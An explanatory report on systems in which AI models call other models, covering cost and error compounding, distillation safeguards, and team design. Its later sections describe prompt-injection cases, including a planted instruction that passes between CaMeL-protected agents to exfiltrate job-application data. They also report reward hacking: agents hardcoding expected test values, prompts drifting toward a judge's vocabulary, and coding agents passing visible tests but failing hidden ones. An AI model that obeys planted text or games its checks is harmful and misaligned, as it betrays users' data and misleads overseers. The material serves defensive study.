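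Anthropic now checks that the system prompt (the developer's instructions), the tools and all messages before the reasoning block are unchanged. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning instead. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every account. For four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On several models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it, so a banned distiller can't use its collected blocks in an unlinked account.

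The check also affects honest developers. A harness might shorten an old conversation to save money, or remove a tool the model no longer needs, and either change makes the check fail. Anthropic has added ways to make these edits without causing an error.

Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict which models in a team can read each other's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from any Fable model. If Fable plans a task and hands the conversation to Opus, the API drops the plan's reasoning, and Opus gets only the visible text. Anthropic says it restricts such transfers because less capable models have weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows models to reuse each other's reasoning only within one family, such as GPT-5.6.

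Outsiders can therefore pass encrypted reasoning between models without being able to read it. This could help mixed teams of models that save money by having a strong model plan and a cheaper one do the work, but they would have to pass the reasoning from the stronger model to the weaker one, and Anthropic blocks that direction.

Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain dangerous skills, for example in cyberattacks, without Anthropic's safeguards. That is plausible, since those safeguards include separate classifiers that a copy wouldn't have. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing copies, and its notice doesn't include enough detail for outsiders to judge how much copying took place or how well the copies worked.

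Hiding reasoning and logprobs makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it, because the final answers are still useful training data. A provider can't withhold those answers from a paying customer, so it can only try to recognize suspicious accounts. Anthropic also uses classifiers for this.

### Competition and the cost of support

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason is behind a restriction, since both usually justify the same ones. Internal states would reveal more than text or logprobs, because a competitor could use them to train a copy that matches the original layer by layer, not only in its answers.

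Full probabilities and internal states would also take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each token of output would come with 200 kilobytes of probabilities. A 500-token reply would come with 100 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes of text. An internal state of 8,192 numbers takes 16 kilobytes per token for a single layer, and a large model has dozens of layers. This volume rules out sending everything, but providers could still send short lists of probabilities or the states from selected layers.

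Each feature a provider exposes is also a commitment, because developers write software that depends on it. If the provider later changes how its models work, it has to support the old behavior or break that software. Anthropic broke a good deal of such software in 2026, when the move from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 involved four breaking changes, including the loss of forced tool calls.

### The case for deeper access

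*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that safety auditors need access to a model's internals. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can find that a model misbehaves but has trouble finding out why, and may miss failures that nobody thought to prompt for. Access to weights and internal states allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model works, and fine-tuning to bring out abilities that training has suppressed. The paper also calls for giving auditors documents and data about how a company built and tested its model.

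Developers can give deep access to a model without handing over a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers keep control of a powerful system while letting others use it, with permissions that depend on the user and the purpose. Casper and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for audits, such as letting auditors run their own analysis of a model's internals through an API, without downloading the model, or having them work on the company's premises.

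Providers already give some users more access than others, mostly by private arrangement. Carlini and colleagues attacked only the models for which OpenAI had given advance permission, then checked their results with the company and deleted the data. Anthropic offered the full reasoning of Claude 4 to some customers through its sales team. In its list of retiring models, OpenAI directs users of a preview cybersecurity model to the most capable cyber model available to them, rather than to a single replacement. None of these arrangements gives a chess site a way to apply for access to a model's internal states.

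Providers can also give access to auditors more easily than to developers. An audit may involve a few people for a few weeks under a contract, while a product that uses latent tokens would need internal states for every customer request, indefinitely. A provider could meet that need without releasing the states. The developer would upload a small network, such as LLAMIA's projection, and the provider would train and run it alongside the language model and return only text. This would greatly reduce the risk of copying, though the provider would still have to check what the text revealed.

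Fine-tuning services already work roughly this way. The customer supplies examples, the provider trains the model, and the weights stay on the provider's computers. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so it is less likely to offer a more complicated service for latent tokens soon.

### Terms of service and disappearing models

Providers restrict how customers can use even plain text output. Anthropic's terms prohibit the distillation campaigns it describes, and OpenAI's terms have for years barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Neither company objects to distillation in itself. For example, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a setting that stores a model's answers for use in the company's own distillation product.

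A developer who calls a closed model as a tool and shows its answers to a learner is using the service as intended, but saving those answers to train a replacement may not be an intended use. QUEEN, for example, learned to explain chess partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's samples. A company that wanted to sell a chess tutor built the same way would need a lawyer's advice on whether the tutor competes with OpenAI.

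Providers can also retire a model that another company's system depends on. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews. The notice can be shorter if safety or legal compliance requires it. Fine-tuned versions become unavailable along with the model they came from.

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3 are due to shut down on December 11, 2026. Orchestrator-8B made most of its calls to GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It can work from descriptions of their replacements, but a combination tuned to one model's behavior may need retraining. A prompt that got good chess explanations from o3 will also need retesting.

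If a provider had to withdraw a model overnight, any system that depended on it would have to switch to another model or stop working. Developers of a harness can prepare by keeping a second model ready and testing the whole combination with it, since a replacement may write different tool calls or handle an engine's answers less well.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer does later, and the user can read every probability and internal state. The license may still set conditions, and the user has to pay for the hardware.

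The main price is ability. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

The lag matters less when the specialist model solves most of the problem, as in chess, where strong engines are open. With full access to one of these engines, QUEEN's small language model reached a much higher chess rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its explanations were worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's, as graded by Sol itself. For a chess tutor, the weaker explanations could outweigh the better moves, so a closed model that receives the engine's analysis as text may be the better choice.

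## What happens when models call models repeatedly

A called model can make calls of its own. To prepare a chess student's opening repertoire, a language model might start five subagents, one for each opening, and each of those might start five more for the main variations. Small costs and error rates add up across these calls, so delegation that works well once can fail or become very expensive when models repeat it.

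### Teams, chains and recursion

In a parallel team, an orchestrator splits a task, starts several subagents at once and combines their results. Each subagent has its own context. Willison considers this the main advantage, because a subagent can read a lot of material without using up the orchestrator's token limit.

In a chain, each model works on the previous model's output. For example, one model might write a chess lesson and the next might check it for mistakes. Course slides from UT Austin recommend giving a reviewer the evidence it needs instead of the full history of the work, because that history includes every compromise the first model made.

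A recursive language model calls copies of itself on parts of its input. Researchers at MIT proposed this design in 2025. The harness stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the input, split it and pass each part to a copy of itself. The calls exchange only text, so the method works with closed models too.

Suppose a file of 10,000 chess games contains 6 million tokens, and someone wants to know how often a player who gave up a queen went on to win. The model could send 100,000 tokens to each of 60 copies of itself. If each copy returns 500 tokens, the original model reads 30,000 tokens instead of 6 million, and ordinary code can add up the counts. But no copy receives the whole file, so if the question were whether any two games contain the same sacrifice, the copies could miss a match between games sent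 to different copies.

All of these arrangements treat a called model as a tool, with a defined request and result. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents already work together efficiently this way. They have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### One run of Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the parallel team behind Claude's Research feature. One test question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A run has five stages:

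1. The orchestrator plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts three to five subagents at once. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and a limit on what to cover.
3. Each subagent searches, evaluates what it finds and searches again, then returns its findings.
4. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents.
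5. Once it has enough, a separate agent matches the report's claims to their sources and adds citations.

The team found the board members. A single agent, which searched one step at a time, did not.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 40 to 76. Anthropic also found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat, nearly 4 times as many as a single agent.

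The extra tokens may explain much of the gain. When Anthropic analyzed scores on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 percent of the variance. The 90.2 percent figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from using more tokens.

Poor division of work wastes tokens. In an early version, the orchestrator gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025.

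Running subagents in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. But the orchestrator waits for every subagent in a group to finish before it continues, so each group takes as long as its slowest subagent. If each subagent has a 10 percent chance of getting stuck on a slow search, a group of five has a 41 percent chance of a delay, and a group of ten has a 65 percent chance.

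### How calls and errors add up

If every model starts *k* subagents, and this continues for *d* levels, the number of calls is

N = k + k² + … + kᵈ = k(kᵈ − 1) / (k − 1).

If each model calls five subagents, three levels make 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 calls. A fourth level brings the total to 780. With ten subagents per model, three levels make 1,110 calls.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a call that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 48 cents, so the 155 calls cost about $74 and the 780 calls about $374. The orchestrator at the top made only five of these calls itself.

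Errors add up as well. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99 percent each, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect run rises to 90 percent. At 99 percent, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps.

This calculation is too pessimistic for many real tasks. An agent may retry a search that returned nothing useful, and some steps don't affect the result. The damage from an error also depends on how the work is arranged. In a chain, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In a team that looks up board members, a failed subagent might only leave out one company. With 155 calls that each have a 99 percent chance of success, there would be about 1.6 errors on average and a 21 percent chance of none.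 One or two gaps may leave a list useful but would invalidate a proof.

### Why a reliable checker beats another opinion

Suppose a checker catches a share *c* of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the harness repeats a step until the checker accepts it. The accepted result is then right with probability

s = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

For steps that succeed 99 percent of the time, this gives:

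| Share of errors caught | Accepted step is right | All 100 steps are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Real checkers also reject some right steps. If a checker does this to a share *f* of them, the formula becomes

s = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

When c = f, the checker rejects right and wrong steps equally often, so *s* equals *p* and the retries cost money without improving anything. A language model that reviews chess moves without being able to judge them comes close to this case. If it also rewrites the moves, it can do harm, as gpt-oss-120b did when it revised its own descriptions of chess strategies.

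Asking several models and taking a majority vote helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Now suppose all three get the same tenth of the questions wrong, perhaps because they learned the same false fact, and their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 87 percent. Adding more such models cannot raise this above 90 percent.

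A chess engine checks a move better than another language model does because it searches the position and finds replies that both models may have missed. A proof checker verifies every logical step, so a fluent argument with a gap fails. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the right answer.

Each of these checks has a limit. An engine will analyze the wrong board if it is given one. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Tests cover only the cases their author included, and an agent can cheat on them, as the cheap models did when they wrote the expected value into their code. People or ordinary software still have to make sure that the check matches the task, but they need to do this only once for a check that may run thousands of times.

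### When teams beat a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers software joins together without comparing them;
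- an orchestrator with subagents;
- peers that debate with one another;
- a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs subagents that can also exchange messages.

Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
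| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | About 55% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | About 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

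The financial tasks divided naturally among agents. One could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, without waiting for each other. The crafting tasks didn't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the two kinds of task were almost equally complex, so complexity doesn't explain the difference.

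Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents usually made results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 percent. But in their own data, debating peers improved on a single agent that succeeded at 62.9 percent of office tasks, and an orchestrator worsened results on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time. For software repair and command-line work, they ran only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

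The statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of combinations it hadn't seen, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining about 37 percent of their variation.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. When they counted failed tasks instead, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success once they accounted for a team's other features.

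A taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues classifies these errors into 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Raters applied it consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88 out of 1. Some failures come from poor specification, such as the vague instruction about semiconductors. Others come from misalignment between agents, as when Anthropic's early subagents distracted one another with constant updates. The rest are verification failures, as when an orchestrator accepts a wrong finding.

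Stronger models seem to need teams less. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) had agents build complete programs from specifications and scored the programs with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single agent could get much of it more cheaply. Some tasks included a working version of the program to imitate, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent achieved most of the team's gain when given a one-sentence instruction to examine that version first. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checked its own work more often, so subagents helped it less. Zhang also found that on long tasks, a single agent made faster early progress if it periodically restarted with an empty context. A team gets this benefit automatically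 because each subagent starts with an empty context. The teams' code was also more modular, with more files and shorter functions, which could matter to people maintaining it.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on another programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests considering a single agent at higher effort instead of a team.

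### A thousand agents or one

Two Anthropic publications from late 2026 seem to give opposite advice about teams of agents. One reports that a thousand agents proved a famous theorem, and the other recommends that companies use fewer subagents.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians had expected a Lean version to take years. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles proved this in 1995 in 129 pages, but a Lean proof must include every step that a human proof leaves out. Anthropic reports that the Lean version has 13 million lines, includes 29,500 intermediate theorems and took about 6 billion output tokens.

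The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it follows from. An agent can split a statement further or find one that is ready to prove. Each proof has its own file, so many agents can work without editing the same text. The researcher gave only occasional directions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

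Lean checked the finished proof. Separate software ruled out a valid proof of the wrong statement by confirming that the proved theorem matched Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one orchestrator and 999 helpers. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the first run's output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

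This shows that a strong model can organize a very large team with general tools once the task is well divided. It doesn't show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than dozens, because the second team used a newer model and had a head start. Anthropic gave it a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, the definitions they required and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof.

The team also worked faster than a single agent could have. The second run produced about 2 billion output tokens, which would take one agent about 230 days to write at a constant 100 tokens per second. At Fable 5.2's price, that output alone would cost about $80,000, and the first run's output would cost about $240,000.

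Adding agents speeds up only the work that they can do at the same time. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in order, *n* agents can be at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. With 1,000 agents and only 5 percent of the work in order, the limit is about 20 times as fast. A large proof suits a team because thousands of its parts can proceed separately, each part has an exact statement, and Lean can reject a bad one before other agents build on it.

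Programming can have some of the same advantages. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor. Linux is a demanding test of a compiler, and it already exists, so nobody has to write one.

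Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that give each department or type of problem its own subagent, until the system looks like the company's organization chart. At one company, a dozen specialist subagents behind the customer-facing agent slowed its replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic recommends moving such routers, planners and specialists into one agent loop. The agent loads "skills", written instructions for a particular kind of work, only when it needs them.

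In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than a team of subagents, and often cost less and responded faster. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on Anthropic's advice against overusing subagents, notes that one customer measured roughly twice the speed and that Anthropic doesn't name its customers. Outsiders therefore can't check the comparisons, though the results agree with what Kim and colleagues found on tasks whose steps depend on each other.

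Splitting a task among several agents can be a poor choice when each step depends on the one before. To handle a refund request, for example, an agent has to find the order, read the policy, decide and reply. If a separate subagent handles each step, every handoff is a summary that may leave out something the customer said. A proof checker also can't verify that the reply was fair or polite.

The two publications are therefore compatible. Anthropic still recommends subagents when tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, when too much context makes a single agent measurably worse, or when it has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The Fermat project clearly met the first condition. A chess site could apply the same test. Analyzing 10,000 games suits a team of agents that uses Stockfish to check its work, but explaining one game to one student probably needs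 only a single agent and an engine.

### When to stop

Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or kept searching for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then added effort rules to the orchestrator's prompt. Finding a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents.

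A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, so the harness should also enforce a limit on the whole tree of calls. If each agent may spend $1 and start five others with the same allowance, three levels of subagents can cost $155 without any agent exceeding its allowance. If each agent must instead divide its remaining budget among its subagents, the whole tree costs at most $1. Similarly, Anthropic says that requests from Claude Code's subagents count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

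Retries need a limit because some tasks are impossible. Suppose 90 percent of tasks are solvable, and an attempt at a solvable task succeeds half the time. The first attempt has a 45 percent chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the task is solvable drops to 53 percent, so a fourth attempt has a 26 percent chance of success. After five failures, the next attempt has only an 11 percent chance. In UT Austin's course, reviews between models end after three rounds and the disagreement is escalated. According to the slides, students should also set a budget and a stopping rule every time they hand work to a subagent.

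Models can also stop too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes ends its turn with a list of unfinished work or gives up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, especially at low or medium effort. The guide also warns that the model can start more subagents than a task needs. During the 28.7-hour Fermat run, the harness sent the orchestrator 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to continue.

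A reliable checker makes it much easier to decide when to stop. The Fermat agents could stop once Lean had accepted all 60 statements on their list. A research agent has no such signal, because failing to find another source doesn't prove that none exists. It has to stop when further searching no longer seems worthwhile, and its report should list the questions it couldn't answer.

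## How errors, attacks and bad incentives pass between models

A subagent can return a wrong answer by accident, or because an outsider planted text for it to read, because it was working toward a flawed score, or because its instructions conflicted with another agent's. In each case, every call can run correctly and the caller can still do harm by acting on the result.

### Believing a bad source

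A caller that can't check an answer has to decide how much to trust it. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this by having each model make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a simulated world it couldn't observe. Four scripted "scouts" sent the model partly overlapping reports, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

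Another test penalized the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

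Making a model more suspicious would help with the lying scout but hurt in the group decision, so the caller has to judge each source instead of relying on a single setting for trust. If Stockfish and a language model disagree about who is winning a chess game, the caller should use Stockfish's evaluation, but the caller has no such rule when two language models disagree.

### Text that acts as an instruction

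A called model can also return text that the caller obeys. Suppose a chess-tutoring model reads players' comments on their games, and one comment contains a request addressed to the tutor. If the tutor carries out the request, this is a prompt injection, because the model has treated text in its input as an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) traces prompt injection to how language models receive input. A model gets the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls in a single context, whereas an ordinary program has separate inputs for separate purposes. Markers can show where the untrusted text begins and ends, but nothing forces the model to treat that text differently.

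Whether a model obeys depends partly on its internal state. *TrustMI* (2026) identifies a direction *v* in a model's activations that corresponds to trust in its user, and adds a multiple of it to the internal state at a given layer:

h ← h + αv.

In one example, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B read a list of bank transactions that contained a planted request to send money. With α = −2, it refused the transfer and finished the user's task, but with α = +2, it complied with the request. Commercial APIs don't give developers the access this method needs.

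### Separating data from commands

A stronger defense is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The planner receives the user's request and the available tools but no outside text, while the reader processes the outside text and has no tools. An instruction planted in that text can corrupt the reader's summary but can't trigger an action.

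*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a system called CaMeL that puts this into practice. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. One rule might prevent the agent from sending private data to anyone not authorized to read it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether this protection survives when agents call each other. They built a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user wanted a summary of some job applications sent to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The run went like this:

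1. The database agent fetched the records, which its planner never saw.
2. The orchestrator's reader summarized them, and the orchestrator's planner never saw the summary.
3. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction and sent the data to the outside address.

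Every agent followed its own rules, but the text left one agent as data and reached the next as a command. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, where agents can use the result of one call in the next, some user request will let outside data influence a planner.

Their solution is to give each call two channels. A chess site's orchestrator might write:

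```
email_agent(
    message="Send the student the attached lesson.",
    variables={"lesson": lesson}
)
```

The email agent's planner reads the message but not the contents of the lesson. The software blocks any call whose message depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator can't paste the lesson into the message by mistake.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts on each model.

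| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with two channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still succeeded were all boundary laundering. Two older models accounted for 94 percent of the successful attacks on unprotected systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite resisted most attacks, but it completed only 28 percent of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the planted instructions. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every frontier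 model in a large test.

The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these two losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points. One reason is that the planner has to write its whole program before any data arrives, so it can't revise the program after an unexpected reply.

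CaMeL also costs more to run than an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

Benchmarks can make any defense look better than it is. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that attacks selected from existing tests never succeeded against a recent model, even without a defense, while newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time. A defense called CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 percent, but the agent then completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. Another defense, PromptArmor, let 7.5 percent of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90 percent. These figures are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a set of about 40 cases, so the two defenses may differ by only two successful attacks. The difference in task completion is much too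 large to be chance.

Separating data from commands doesn't make the data true. If someone tampers with a chess engine so that it recommends losing moves, a CaMeL agent will pass those moves on to the student without breaking any rule.

### Revising toward a flawed score

Similar failures can happen without an attack. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what it is supposed to measure. It is a familiar problem in training, but it can also happen while a model is in use. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits Pan and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2024. The models exploited feedback in their context, with no change to their parameters, so the effect is called in-context reward hacking.

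Suppose one model writes a chess lesson and another grades it. The first model then revises the lesson with the earlier version, the grade and any comments in its context. After several rounds, that context is a record of what raised the grade. If the grader gives too much credit for technical terms, each version will have more of them, whether or not they help students learn.

Wahi reports on a production system in which software revised a model's prompt to improve its scores. After one revision adopted the vocabulary a judge preferred, the judge went from accepting 23.1 percent of the model's reasons to accepting 80.0 percent. The model's job was to identify defects, and its precision at that didn't change. A prompt like this does more damage than a single bad answer because the system reuses it for every later request.

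### Choosing the best of many candidates

A system can exploit a flawed score without any revision, just by writing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Wahi works through an example with five possible outputs. Here they are as five kinds of chess explanation, with Wahi's numbers and invented labels:

| Explanation | How often the model writes it | True quality | Grader's score |
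| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Right but vague | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Right and clear | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Padded with jargon | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Impressive nonsense | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader is right about the first three kinds, which make up 96 percent of what the model writes, so it would look reliable in an ordinary test. But it is wrong about two rare kinds, which it ranks highest.

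Let Fᵢ be the chance that a single explanation scores no higher than kind *i*. The best of *n* explanations is then of kind *i* with probability

Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ.

With 100 candidates, for example, the chance of getting impressive nonsense is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent, although the model writes it only once in 200 attempts. The averages work out as follows:

| Candidates | Grader's score | True quality |
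| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing the explanation that the grader scores highest from a few candidates helps a lot because it removes the wrong ones. Beyond eight candidates, quality falls while the score keeps rising, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worse than a single unselected explanation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. A developer who sees only the grader's scores can't tell where it is.

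A separate safety filter doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that the filter's mistakes determine which unsafe answers remain, and the grader's mistakes determine which answer is chosen. Suppose one answer in 500 is unsafe and gets past the filter. Among 100 candidates, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one such answer, and if the grader mistakenly ranks it first, the user sees it.

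### Why a chess engine is harder to fool

Selecting moves with a chess engine is much safer than selecting explanations with a language model. Wahi notes that inaccurate scores do no harm as long as they put the options in the right order. If a grader gave every answer 0.2 too much, the best answer would still win. Stockfish's evaluations aren't perfect, but they rank moves very well, so a language model that proposes 20 moves and plays the one the engine ranks highest will usually do better than one that proposes only two.

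The engine has two defenses besides searching for the opponent's best reply. It doesn't take the argument for a move as input, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. Each position also has few legal moves, so a rare mistake is less likely to go unnoticed.

This protection covers only the moves, as in QUEEN's training, so software that chose among 100 chess lessons this way would have no basis for choosing a true explanation over a false one.

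### Passing the tests without building the program

In programming, tests seem almost as reliable a check as a chess engine, because each test either passes or fails. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how well tests work as a check on coding agents. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and selecting separately, and a hidden test might use all three in one query.

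The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible − hidden.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but did worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. But program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so larger programs don't always have large gaps.

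Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model closed the gap completely, and neither did more attempts. Some runs improved, but the worst often got worse as they went on, because each fix helped with a visible test without repairing the underlying design.

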